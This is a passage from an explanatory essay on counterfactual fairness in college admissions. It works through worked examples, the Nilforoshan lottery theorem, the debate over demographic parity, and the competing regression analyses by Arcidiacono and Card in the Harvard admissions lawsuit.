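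In the example, a rule that admits everyone whose merit is at least 70 satisfies the lemma. But the office sees scores rather than merit, and can work out merit only by adding 8 points to Black applicants' scores. Like the insurer with the red cars, it has to take race into account to be fair in this sense, which the colour-blind principle forbids.

The lemma also has a loophole. If the analyst protects only the applicant's own race, the office could mark people down for their mothers' race and still pass, because an applicant's race does not cause their mother's. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mother's race should then be protected too. Silva, one of those colleagues, has since played down that advice, arguing in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the definition does not specify which attributes to protect and that the choice is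 a value judgment.

### The law school experiment

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues tested their method on an older survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, undergraduate grades, entrance exam score and average grade in the first year of law school. They wanted to predict the first-year average without letting race or sex influence the prediction. Because they believed that race and sex had affected all the grades and scores, they had no observed measure of ability that they could use under the lemma.

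They therefore built two predictors from things they could not observe. For Fair K, they assumed that a student's unobserved "knowledge" affects all three marks and is independent of race and sex, and they estimated it from the survey. For Fair Add, they predicted each student's undergraduate grades and exam score from race and sex alone, then used only the difference between the actual marks and these predictions. This meant that a student counted as strong by doing better than others of the same race and sex.

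| Predictor | What it uses | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | everything except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | marks relative to others of the same race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The root mean squared error was about 5 to 6 percent higher for the two fair predictors than for the full one. It is hard to say how much of a drawback this is, because the predictors were built to predict first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues themselves considered biased. A predictor that corrects for bias should be somewhat less accurate at predicting biased grades.

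They also checked whether the two ordinary predictors were unfair. They assumed the model with "knowledge" in it was true, used it to simulate students, changed the students' race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race clearly shifted the full model's predictions and shifted the unaware model's somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex was only weakly linked to grades and test scores in the fitted model.

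This check could not show whether the model was right, because the model generated the simulated students. Kusner and colleagues answer that such simulations are normal in machine learning and that they wanted to see how the method behaves with limited data. That is a fair reason to run the experiment, but the results are not evidence that race lowered anyone's exam score by a particular amount. *FairPFN* (2025) uses data from the same national study but starts from a slightly different diagram, in which race affects first-year grades both directly and indirectly.

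### Removing the injustice instead of the race

Both tests imagine Maya as white. Someone who thinks the wrong lies in how society treated her might prefer to keep her Black and imagine that she had not been mistreated. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?*, a 2022 workshop paper, separates the effects of race from those of racism in this way and argues that different counterfactuals lead to systematically different measurements. The paper draws on disability studies, where the contrast is easy to see. To find out why a wheelchair user cannot enter a building, we can imagine that the person could walk or that the building had a ramp.

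In Maya's case the two approaches give the same result, because she would score 74 either way. The results differ if white applicants have gained from the injustice. Suppose Black applicants lose 5 points and white applicants gain 3, so the gap is still 8. Let U now stand for the score a person would get without the injustice. Marcus, a Black applicant, scores 64, so his U is 69. If he were white, he would score 72 and get in. Without the injustice, he would score 69 and the office would reject him, provided the cutoff stayed at 70.

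A plus of 8 therefore gives Marcus the same score as his white version, including 3 points that nobody would have in a just world. A plus of 5 gives him the score he would have had without the injustice, but he still has to compete with white applicants who keep their extra 3 points. With a plus of 5, the office would reject Marcus at 69 and admit a white applicant with the same U at 72.

The disagreement depends partly on holding the cutoff fixed. If places are limited, the office can give Black applicants a plus of 8 and raise the cutoff to 73. It then admits exactly the people whose U is at least 70, as it would in a world without the injustice, and rejects both Marcus and his white version. The disagreement is harder to avoid when the standard doesn't depend on who else applies, as with a minimum credit score for a loan. Silva makes the related point that admission offers depend on the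 whole pool of applicants, while the original criterion was designed for predictions about one person at a time.

Economists have made similar splits. Cotton (1988), in *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials*, divided the part of a racial wage gap that is due to discrimination into a cost to Black workers and a benefit to white workers. This split requires an estimate of what everyone would earn without discrimination, which cannot be worked out from the size of the gap alone.

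Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, turned something close to this third counterfactual into an experiment. They asked real hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs:

- Set A had distinctively white names and the work experience that white applicants typically accumulate.
- Set B had distinctively Black names and the same distribution of work experience as set A.
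- Set C had distinctively Black names and less work experience, in line with an earlier study of how often employers turned Black applicants away.

The managers rated set C about 20 percent of a standard deviation below set A. The difference between A and B, which is what an ordinary résumé experiment measures, was small and statistically insignificant. Nearly all of the gap was between B, the résumés Black workers would have had without earlier discrimination, and C, the résumés they actually have. The gap appeared even though Bohren and colleagues had told the managers about the earlier discrimination.

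An attribute-flip test on these managers would have found almost nothing wrong, so the experiment is good evidence that the choice of counterfactual matters outside invented examples. But in set B, Bohren and colleagues gave Black applicants the experience that white applicants have now. If some white applicants got their jobs because employers had turned Black applicants away, white applicants would have had less experience in a world without discrimination, and the comparison would overstate what Black applicants lost. They have since published a version of the paper (2025) with a field experiment on how discrimination accumulates over several rounds of hiring.

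*Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* also discusses assimilation. Suppose that, to protect her from racism, Maya's parents moved to a white suburb and discouraged her from speaking as her cousins do. Her file may now look much like a white applicant's, so a comparison with her white version would show little effect of race and would miss what her family gave up.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, also keep a person's race fixed, but their method does not remove the injustice. (Loftus also co-wrote the original definition.) They leave every mechanism in the model unchanged and ask what different starting conditions would have led to a different decision. Their example is an employer who hires anyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority, so the minority has fewer ways to get the job.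 In the example with Marcus, an office with no plus would admit a white applicant with a U of 67, but a Black applicant only with a U of at least 75. We can compare those numbers without asking who anyone would have been as a member of another race.

Imagining a world without the injustice is also difficult, because racism consists of many practices and the analyst has to say which of them would disappear. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a 2022 conference abstract, suggests instead estimating the effect of race first and then looking for the mechanisms that produce it, some of which a policy might change.

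### Allowing some effects of race

To apply path-specific fairness, the analyst sorts the routes from race to the decision into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and tests only the unacceptable ones.

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) explain the idea with a diagram of college admissions. Race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect both her preparation and her admissions test score. Preparation also affects the score. The committee sees only the score and the applicant's race. It may consider weaker preparation a legitimate reason to reject someone, but not unequal access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. It would then check what happens when race changes along the path from race through opportunities directly to the test score, while preparation stays the same.

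Suppose that Maya lost 6 of her 8 points through weaker preparation and 2 through bias in the test itself. Without that bias, she would score 68. If the committee has decided that it may consider race directly, the comparison keeps her plus in both cases. Her total is 71 with the bias and 73 without it, so she gets in either way. The office rejects the Black applicant with a merit of 72, whose total is 69, but would have offered that applicant a place at 71 without the bias, so this decision fails the fairness test.

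Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this combination, with an affirmative action policy on the allowed route and biased tests on the forbidden one. To satisfy their definition for every applicant, the office could replace the test with one that measures preparation accurately. Adding 2 points to Black applicants' scores would not work, because the comparison leaves the direct use of race unchanged. The applicant would keep the 2 added points and also get back the 2 lost to the biased test.

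The other tests are special cases of path-specific fairness. Forbidding every route from race to the decision gives the total-effect test, and forbidding only the direct route gives the attribute-flip test. Whether a plus passes a path-specific test therefore depends on how the analyst classifies the direct route. An opponent of affirmative action could accept the whole framework and still forbid the plus.

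*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies a similar breakdown to scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Race might affect the score directly or through the defendant's prior record. It might also be correlated with the score without causing it, because both are related to something else, such as birthplace. Comparing average scores by race mixes all three.

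Kusner and colleagues already saw the need for path-specific fairness when they discussed Berkeley's graduate admissions from the 1970s. Women had a lower overall admission rate than men, largely because they applied to more competitive courses. A total-effect test counts this gap as unfair because sex affects the choice of course, which affects the decision. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this example, if nothing influences both sex and admission, the original definition requires equal admission rates for men and women. A university can therefore violate the definition even if all its departments treat the sexes alike.

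Kusner and colleagues judged the difference in admission rates acceptable if the choice of course was under the applicant's control. They acknowledged that culture might have influenced the choice but thought free will overrode that influence. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from mathematics could look at the same records and judge the effect of sex on admission through course choice to be unfair.

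Lily Hu, writing in Phenomenal World, doubts that the causal reasoning adds much. She thinks our moral judgments about the results determine how we classify the routes. If we find the results fair, we will say we classified the routes correctly, and if not, we will reclassify them. She seems right about the classification, but she underrates what we can learn from the diagram. A committee that has agreed to correct for biased tests still has to find out whether the bias amounts to 2 points or 8, which it can't determine from its moral views.

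### Why nobody can observe merit

So far the example has stipulated that Black applicants lose 8 points. An analyst working from real records sees a score of 66 and has to infer the merit behind it. That merit, U, is something like what Maya would have known with better schools. If worse schools taught her less, U is higher than what she actually knows on the day she applies.

The inference also requires knowing how the same person would have scored as a member of another race, and no record contains both scores. Silva uses a bell-curve model to show how much the estimate of the missing score can vary. Suppose white applicants average 70 and Black applicants 62, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Maya's 66 is 4 points above the Black average. If a white Maya would be equally far above the white average, she would score 74. But the two scores may be only loosely related, because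 different things help students at different schools. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guess for the white Maya is 72, and she has only about a 59 percent chance of reaching 70. With no correlation, the best guess is 70.

All three versions fit the records equally well. Even an experiment that assigned race at random could not show which is correct, because each person would still have only one race and one score. Kusner and colleagues admit that such assumptions are generally "unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable. An analyst can at least report the range of answers consistent with the data. If the correlation is between 0 and 1, the white Maya's expected score is between 70 and 74.

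Silva used the model to argue against the claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) that the two requirements are more or less equivalent. Demographic parity means admitting the same share of each group. If merit has the same distribution in both groups, a plus of 8 achieves this whatever the correlation is, but it gives each person the same treatment as their counterpart only if everyone lost exactly 8 points. If some lost 16 and others none, the plus is too small for some and too large for others. A counterfactually fair rule can also violate demographic parity, because groups may differ in ways that race did not cause, and the rule may take those differences into account.

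Some evidence could make a gap of 8 points more plausible. If Black students do better at college than white students with the same score, the score probably understated their ability. If they do no better, the result is harder to interpret, because whatever lowered their scores may also be lowering their college grades. Studies of similar children at better and worse schools could show how much of the gap comes from schooling. Kusner and colleagues recommend testing whatever can be tested in a model and treating the rest as "conjectures".

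An estimate based only on applicants may also miss people who didn't apply because of obstacles they faced. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* gives the example of a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study. Anyone who gets that far is probably exceptional, yet the model could treat her as average. Silva answers that if nobody would have scored lower without the disability, a sensible fair predictor will rank her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same score. But the two could still tie, because if only exceptional disabled students apply, their average score may match everyone else's, in which case the model will find no gap to correct.

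Silva takes more seriously the worry that a fair score may not help an applicant whose obstacles continue. Maya might be admitted for a merit of 74 and then struggle, because the disadvantages that lowered her score by 8 points are still there. A bank that lends to a business owner whose customers are prejudiced faces the same problem. Silva proposes spreading the burden of failure, for instance with public money to back such loans or an easy transfer to a more suitable course. Kusner and colleagues hope that fair lending would produce more successful businesses and weaken the prejudice over time, "as in affirmative action".

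## Requiring counterfactual fairness in admissions decisions

A college can use a counterfactual fairness test to check its decisions, or it can require every decision to pass the test. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied how this requirement would affect a college that wants both a diverse class and students who graduate. They used the total-effect version of the test, which takes earlier disadvantage into account. Even so, they concluded that policies that meet such requirements almost always leave the college with fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had.

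### A college with two goals

In their model, the college sees each applicant's race and test score and sets that applicant's chance of admission. It has a fixed number of places, and everyone it admits enrols. One racial group, the target group, is underrepresented. The value of admitting an applicant is

u = p + λg,

where p is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, g is 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everyone else, and λ is the weight on diversity, which can be zero but not negative. If λ is 1/4, a target-group applicant with a 50 percent chance of graduating counts the same as another applicant with a 75 percent chance.

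People at the college may disagree about λ. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them would prefer some other policy that fills the same places, from those who care only about graduation to those who care mostly about diversity. In this model, that means the other policy produces more graduates and admits at least as many people from the target group. Any policy that is not dominated ranks the applicants within each group by their chance of graduating and admits those above a cutoff. The cutoff can differ between groups, so affirmative action can take this form.

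### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, competing for 50,000 places. Applicants in the target group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and scores. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave everyone a 50 percent chance of admission, whatever their race or score.

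The paper shows the results on a graph, without a table of values. The equations in its appendix are enough for a rough calculation of the lottery and two alternatives:

| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 31,000 |
| Top-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 38,500 |
| Same score cutoff for everyone | 10,000 | 39,500 |

The graph marks degrees only from 22,000 to 30,000, so it probably reflects somewhat different settings. Admitting the top half of each group yields about 7,500 more graduates than the lottery, with the same diversity. If the college admitted slightly more than half of the target group, it would get both more graduates and more diversity than with the lottery.

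The attribute-flip test requires a single cutoff. This admits far fewer people from the target group than the lottery does, so the lottery is "less diverse" only in comparison with race-conscious admissions, which the Supreme Court ruled against in 2023. Yet in this simulation, no other policy beats the single cutoff on both diversity and number of graduates. Scores are noisy and the target group's average is lower, so a target-group applicant is, on average, slightly less prepared than another applicant with the same score. A college that cared only about graduates would therefore set a higher cutoff for the target group. Compared with that policy, a single cutoff produces slightly fewer graduates but more diversity.

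### How general the result is

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that policies satisfying several causal definitions of fairness are strongly Pareto dominated for "almost every" population. In their slides, they explain the phrase using a population with only three possible scores. If we picked the share of people with each score at random, the probability of picking an exception would be zero, although exceptions exist.

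The proof depends on having more requirements than choices. With two groups, the college sets two cutoffs, but because it has to fill its places, choosing one cutoff determines the other. That leaves one free choice, which usually isn't enough to satisfy a definition that imposes a separate requirement for each kind of applicant. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, adds only one requirement, so a policy can satisfy it without being dominated.

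The theorem assumes that everyone at the college would rank the applicants within a group in the same order, and that no large share of applicants are exactly tied in value. It also assumes that every category of applicants in the fairness definition includes members of every racial group. Counterfactual fairness as usually defined does not meet this last condition, because it compares people with the same full record, which includes race.

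The 2022 paper nonetheless says that the theorem covers counterfactual fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper by largely the same authors, notes that the theorem's conditions cannot hold in this case and relies instead on a separate theorem about lotteries. It also extends the general result to people who value the overall level of diversity, perhaps valuing each increase less as the level rises, rather than giving every target-group student the same bonus.

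### When fairness requires a lottery

The lottery theorem has three conditions:

1. There are finitely many possible records, and each occurs with some positive probability. (An appendix extends the result to continuous scores.)
2. Some part of the record, which may be empty, is unaffected by race.
3. Among people who share that part, anyone might have had any of the other group's records if they had belonged to that group.

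Every counterfactually fair policy then gives the same chance of admission to all applicants who share the part of the record that race does not affect. If the record contains only race and a score that race affects, the college must give everyone the same chance. If it also contains age, which race does not affect, the college may select by age but not by score.

Suppose that white applicants with top scores have the highest chance of admission of any applicants, 90 percent. Counterfactual fairness requires that their chance would also have averaged 90 percent if they had been Black. As Black applicants they would have had a range of scores. Since no applicant's chance is above 90 percent, the average can reach 90 percent only if every Black applicant's chance is exactly 90 percent. By the same argument in reverse, every white applicant must also have a 90 percent chance.

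This argument holds as long as each alternative score has even a tiny probability. Suppose 99 percent of applicants would have had the same score in the other group and 1 percent would not. Admitting only high scorers would break the rule, though few people would call that a serious violation. Rosenblatt and Witter use an approximate version of counterfactual fairness that allows differences in a small fraction of cases, and a score cutoff could satisfy it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues believe that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate criteria, but the lottery theorem does not show this.

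The theorem does not apply if race shifts every score by the same known amount. In the earlier example, Maya scored 66 and would certainly have scored 74 if she had been white. No other counterfactual score was possible, so the third condition fails. A plus of 8 still satisfies counterfactual fairness, as Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge for shifts of this kind. The general theorem would not apply either, because it requires the pairs of actual and counterfactual values to be spread out smoothly, and here one score determines the other. The plus is also not dominated if higher scores mean better chances of graduating and a college that cared only about graduates would give a plus of 8 or less.

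Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways. That seems right, but the data can fit both a constant shift and a varying one, as the bell-curve example showed. An analyst who assumes a constant shift will find that fairness requires a plus of 8, while one who lets the shift vary will find from the same records that it requires a lottery.

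Recent work on fair decision-making over time avoids the lottery by making an assumption of the first kind. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) assumes that a person's history fully determines the relevant hidden factors, much as Maya's score and race determine her merit. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* builds on the same definition. Its method converts people's records into a form in which every policy is counterfactually fair, so an ordinary learning algorithm can look for the best one.

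Nilforoshan and colleagues also found that path-specific fairness required the lottery in their simulation, even though they prohibited only the effect of race through test bias and allowed the college to consider race directly. This conclusion seems too strong, because the comparison in their worked example keeps the applicant's actual race at the moment of decision. A college could therefore practise affirmative action and still pass the test by holding a separate lottery for each group, with better odds for the target group, though it would have to ignore scores.

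### Whether fairness amounts to equal selection rates

If counterfactual fairness were the same as demographic parity, it would usually support affirmative action. Where Black applicants have lower scores on average, a college that selects by score can equalise admission rates only by giving Black applicants a lower cutoff.

Rosenblatt and Witter argue for this equivalence with two theorems. The first is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the model's background factors are independent of race. Each person would get the same decision in either group, and the two groups have the same mix of background factors, so their selection rates must be equal. Silva accepts this for the basic total-effect version under these conditions.

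The second theorem goes in the other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. The proof starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, such as one that scores applicants by their rank within their own racial group. It treats that predictor's output, U, as a background factor that race does not affect, and defines a new predictor that returns U. Changing a person's race in this model does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

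Silva objects that a number does not become a background factor just because it is labelled one, since Maya's rank among Black applicants may differ from the rank she would have had among white applicants. Rosenblatt and Witter answer a similar point from Nilforoshan and colleagues by saying that they can choose their own causal model. Silva's argument is stronger, because a college that could invent its causal model after making its decisions could pass the test with any policy that equalised rates.

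Rosenblatt and Witter also tested the methods that Kusner and colleagues had used on the law school data. The predictions of Fair K, which relies on students' estimated knowledge, showed no detectable difference across groups defined by race and sex (p = 0.95). The predictions of Fair Add, which relies on how students' marks compare with those of others of the same race and sex, clearly differed (p below one in a trillion). Fair Add is counterfactually fair according to its own causal model, so the result suggests that the model wrongly treats part of students' marks as independent of race and sex. Checking predictions against records can therefore refute a causal model of this kind, but passing the check would not prove the model right.

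As recently as 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* repeated the claim of equivalence as established and rejected counterfactual fairness partly because of it.

Equalising selection rates can reduce the number of people selected from a disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined a programme for patients with complex medical needs, using synthetic data modelled on real hospital records. The programme had room for about 1,000 patients. Choosing those most likely to have high medical costs would enrol 205 Black patients, but equalising selection rates would enrol only about 113, because Black patients were more likely to have high costs. Among women aged 25 to 34, however, equalising rates would increase the number of Black patients enrolled.

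### Replies to the case against the rule

Silva thinks much of this criticism mistakes the purpose of counterfactual fairness, which is to select the information that goes into a prediction. A college could predict each applicant's first-year grades in a counterfactually fair way, then use those predictions alongside other goals, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. On this view, it is unsurprising that the criterion alone does not produce the best class and that a coin flip can satisfy it.

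This reply answers the complaint about diversity well, since the college can pursue diversity at the second stage. But Silva concedes that the original paper's abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably, and a regulator who applied the test to the final offers could still reject the policy. The reply is also weaker against the lottery theorem. The argument about averages applies equally to a predicted grade and a chance of admission, so a prediction computed only from the record would have to be the same for everyone. A prediction based on merit itself would not have to be, but the college cannot observe merit.

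*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) considers a more demanding rule, under which race must affect neither the decision nor the expected result. In the counterfactual version, with two groups and two possible decisions, at most one policy satisfies both requirements, and often none does. Suppose a college wants Black applicants and their white counterparts to have equal chances of admission and equal chances of graduating. If the Black applicants would graduate less often whether or not the college admitted them, no policy can achieve both, because the college would have to treat the two groups differently to equalise graduation rates.

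Another reply concerns whose preferences count. Everyone in the model values graduates and gives diversity a weight of at least zero, but nobody values fairness for its own sake. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect decision-makers' interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how decisions affect the distribution of welfare within and between groups.

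A similar worry applies to the admissions model, where p is an applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, not how much admission raises that chance. An applicant who would graduate from another college anyway counts as much as one with the same p who would otherwise drop out. In the simulation, admission helps people with middling preparation most, so a policy meant to increase the total number of graduates would not simply admit the best prepared. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest a similar correction for the medical programme, giving priority to the patients whom enrolment would help most. If the admissions model were corrected in this way, the lottery would have to be compared with its alternatives again.

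Finally, someone may regard counterfactual fairness as a right and accept worse outcomes to protect it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow that a person might prefer a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust and so improves later outcomes, but they object that the ethical basis of the mathematical definitions is often unclear. Someone could defend the colour-blind principle in the same way, accepting a less diverse class in order to ignore race.

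An applicant might plausibly have a right not to lose a place because discrimination lowered her score, but it is less clear why that right should stop a college from considering scores at all. If the college cannot know exactly how much discrimination lowered each score, correcting the scores imperfectly seems to respect the right better than a lottery, which also ignores everything the applicants have learned.

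## Estimating the effect of race from admissions records

In Maya's case, we knew the size of her plus and how many points she had lost to discrimination. An analyst with real records knows neither. The experts in the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions used regressions to estimate how Harvard treated applicants of different races whose records were otherwise alike. These regressions can reveal a plus or a penalty, but not how many points anyone lost to discrimination before applying.

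Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes any use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014. The economists Peter Arcidiacono and David Card analysed six years of applications, Arcidiacono for SFFA and Card for Harvard. Their work bears on whether Harvard penalised Asian American applicants relative to white applicants, and on whether it gave Black and Hispanic applicants a plus. These are separate questions, because a college could do either without the other.

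### How the regression works

A regression estimates how much each item in a record contributes to an outcome when the other items stay the same. Both experts used a logit, which is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. In simplified form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + r,

where p is an applicant's chance of admission, a is a constant, the x's are items such as test scores, the b's are their weights, and r is the race coefficient. White applicants are the reference group, so their r is zero. For any other group, r measures how its members fare compared with white applicants who have the same x's.

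Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, estimated r at −0.466 for Asian American men who did not come from poor families. (Kinsler had also consulted for SFFA.) Removing that coefficient multiplies a man's odds of admission by about 1.6. A 25 percent chance (odds of 1 to 3) rises to about 35 percent (1.6 to 3), but a 1 percent chance rises only to about 1.6 percent. The penalty was smaller for women.

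The x's are control variables, which an analyst holds fixed while comparing groups. The choice of controls can change the estimated effect of race. In the main sample, Harvard admitted white and Asian American applicants at about the same rate, 5 percent, so a comparison without academic controls shows almost no difference. But 60 percent of the Asian American applicants had a high academic rating, compared with 45 percent of the white applicants. When the regression compares applicants with similar grades and scores, the Asian American coefficient becomes negative.

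| Controls in the regression | Asian American | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 0.057 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| Plus grades and test scores | −0.434 | 1.273 | 2.417 |
| Plus school, neighbourhood and most of Harvard's ratings | −0.466 | 1.959 | 3.772 |
| Plus the personal rating | −0.330 | 2.027 | 3.876 |

The last two rows are for men who did not come from poor families. The coefficients in different rows are not strictly comparable, because logit coefficients are scaled relative to the unexplained variation and tend to grow as the controls explain more.

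Changing r and leaving every x alone is an attribute-flip test. Unlike in the earlier examples, the analyst first has to estimate the admissions rule from decisions about different people. The estimate is reliable only if the factors omitted from the regression are unrelated to race among applicants with the same values of the controls. Much of the argument at trial was about whether that was true.

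### Two models of the same applicants

Arcidiacono's main sample contained 142,728 domestic applicants. It excluded recruited athletes, the children of alumni and of Harvard staff, and people with connections to donors. The excluded applicants are mostly white and receive large preferences. His preferred model pooled all six years of data and had more than 300 controls. It left out Harvard's overall rating, in which Harvard openly considered race, and its personal rating, which Arcidiacono and colleagues believe race also influenced. On this model, Asian American applicants' average chance of admission would have risen from 5.2 percent by about 1 percentage point if Harvard had treated them as white.

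In *Report of David Card, Ph.D*, Card (2017) made two main criticisms of an earlier version of this model. He argued that it contained too little about applicants' schools, neighbourhoods and families, although Harvard reads every grade in that context. He also objected that it pooled the years, although applicants compete only with others in the same year. Card added more context, estimated each year separately and kept the personal rating. The effect of being Asian American was then not statistically significant in any year or on average, and it was positive in four of the six years.

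The first criticism had some merit. When Arcidiacono added school and neighbourhood data, the Asian American coefficient shrank from −0.565 to −0.378, though it grew again once he added most of Harvard's ratings. The second criticism seems to matter less, since Arcidiacono and colleagues report that estimating their own model year by year gives nearly the same penalty.

Harvard also wanted the analysis to include applicants with special connections. Adding all of them except the athletes barely changed the estimate for everyone else. Arcidiacono and colleagues found no sign of a penalty against Asian Americans who had such connections, but fewer than 3 percent of Asian American applicants had them.

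The personal rating made the most difference.

| Model | Without the personal rating | With the personal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono's | penalty of 1.02 points | penalty of 0.54 points |
| Card's | significant penalty, according to Arcidiacono and colleagues | no significant effect |

Arcidiacono's model shows a penalty with or without the rating, so the rating alone does not settle the question. Card's result does not prove that there was no penalty, because a model of a single year includes fewer applicants and can easily miss an effect of half a percentage point.

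### Whether to control for the personal rating

Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, with 1 the best. They gave a 2 or better to 21 percent of white applicants and 18 percent of Asian American applicants. Racial gaps were much larger among applicants with similar academic records. In the top tenth academically, 47 percent of Black applicants received a 2 or better, as did 34 percent of Hispanic, 30 percent of white and 22 percent of Asian American applicants.

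If the personal rating accurately measures qualities that Harvard may reward, an analyst should control for it. Leaving it out would make the race coefficient partly reflect real differences in those qualities. But if officers rate Asian Americans lower because of their race, controlling for the rating hides part of race's effect on admission. The College Fix, a news site, quotes a group of economists who made this second point in a brief supporting SFFA. According to the site, Card accepted that analysts normally leave out a biased variable, but used the rating anyway. The two experts therefore disagreed less about statistical method than about whether this rating was biased.

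Arcidiacono and colleagues offer evidence that race affected the personal rating. Asian American applicants scored as well as or better than white applicants on most of Harvard's other ratings. Alumni who had interviewed the applicants gave high personal marks to about half of each group. Arcidiacono found that Asian Americans were less likely to get a high personal rating from the admissions office, even after he controlled for hundreds of characteristics, including the ratings of teachers' and counsellors' letters. He found no such gap at the University of North Carolina, which SFFA also sued.

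Card answered that models of the personal rating explain only a small part of why applicants' ratings differ, so something other than race could account for the gap. Essays are an obvious candidate, because Harvard did not score them separately. Some evidence also suggests that the gap began before applications reached Harvard. Among the academically strongest applicants, 45 percent of white applicants and 38 percent of Asian Americans had a high rating for the counsellor's letter.

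The experts made opposite guesses about what was missing from the records. Arcidiacono reasoned that a group with stronger recorded credentials probably has stronger unrecorded ones too. Card objected that academic credentials are easier to record than other strengths, and that white applicants were stronger overall on the extracurricular, athletic and personal ratings. His objection is partly circular because he counts the personal rating as evidence. White applicants did much better on the athletic rating, but Asian American applicants did better on the extracurricular one.

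In 2019 the trial judge sided with Harvard. Kang (2024) recounts the reasoning in *Ending Affirmative Action Does Not End Discrimination against Asian Americans*. The judge accepted that a regression should generally leave out variables affected by bias, but treated the personal rating as a valid consideration and found no intentional discrimination. The judge thought implicit bias might have lowered Asian Americans' ratings slightly, but that most of the gap in ratings more likely came from recommendations and other material from outside Harvard, or from real differences between applicants. The judge acknowledged that nobody had fully explained the gap.

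An appeals court upheld the finding, and the Supreme Court hardly discussed it when ruling against Harvard's use of race in 2023. Kang concludes that the Supreme Court did not strike down discrimination against Asian Americans, because no court had found any.

The trial judge's explanation is possible but does not fit all the evidence well. Biased letters should not produce a gap between applicants whose letters received the same ratings, unless officers noticed something in the letters that the ratings missed. Given Arcidiacono's estimates, some penalty seems more likely than not, but its size depends on how much of the gap in personal ratings reflects real differences, and no one can determine that from the records.

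### Treating everyone "as if white"

Harvard acknowledged that it considered race, so the second question was mostly about the size of the advantage it gave. *What the Students for Fair Admissions Cases Reveal About Racial Preferences* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2023) estimated this by keeping each applicant's record unchanged and setting the race coefficients in its admissions model to zero. Among applicants outside the specially connected groups, the average chance of admission fell from 9.5 to 2.3 percent for Black applicants and from 7.2 to 3.0 percent for Hispanic applicants.

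Card replied that race mattered less than other factors in admissions decisions. Race could still have a large average effect, because a plus for race can decide the outcome for borderline applicants. In an example from Arcidiacono's first report, an Asian American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had a 95 percent chance if Harvard had treated him as Black.

If Harvard removed the plus for everyone and changed nothing else, it would admit too few people. To predict the make-up of a full class, Arcidiacono and colleagues therefore added the same amount to every applicant's log odds until the total number of admissions matched the real one. This is the result for the six years together, again without the specially connected applicants:

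| Group | Actual share of those admitted | Simulated share | Change in number admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36.1% | 42.6% | +491 |
| Asian American | 26.9% | 37.5% | +799 |
| Hispanic | 15.8% | 7.8% | −607 |
| Black | 15.5% | 4.3% | −839 |

Card's models gave broadly similar results, so the answer to this question does not depend much on which expert one believes. According to Arcidiacono's second report, Card's models implied that racial preferences had tripled Black admissions and doubled Hispanic admissions.

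The plus for race mattered less where admission was easier. At the University of North Carolina, removing it was estimated to lower the Black share of admitted students from 11.2 to 1.5 percent among out-of-state applicants, but only from 8.7 to 5.6 percent among in-state applicants, about half of whom got in.

The simulation sets every race coefficient to zero, so the 799 extra places for Asian Americans come from ending both the pluses for other groups and the estimated penalty against Asian Americans. A penalty that lowered the chance of admission by 1 percentage point for about 40,000 applicants would account for roughly 400 places, before any adjustment to keep the class the same size.

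Kang uses "negative action" to mean treating Asian Americans worse than white applicants. Under "neutral action", a college treats the two groups alike and includes neither in its affirmative action programme. Harvard could have ended any negative action without changing the plus it gave Black and Hispanic applicants. Likewise, a ban on affirmative action does not stop an admissions officer from marking down Asian Americans on personality.

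### What the simulation holds fixed

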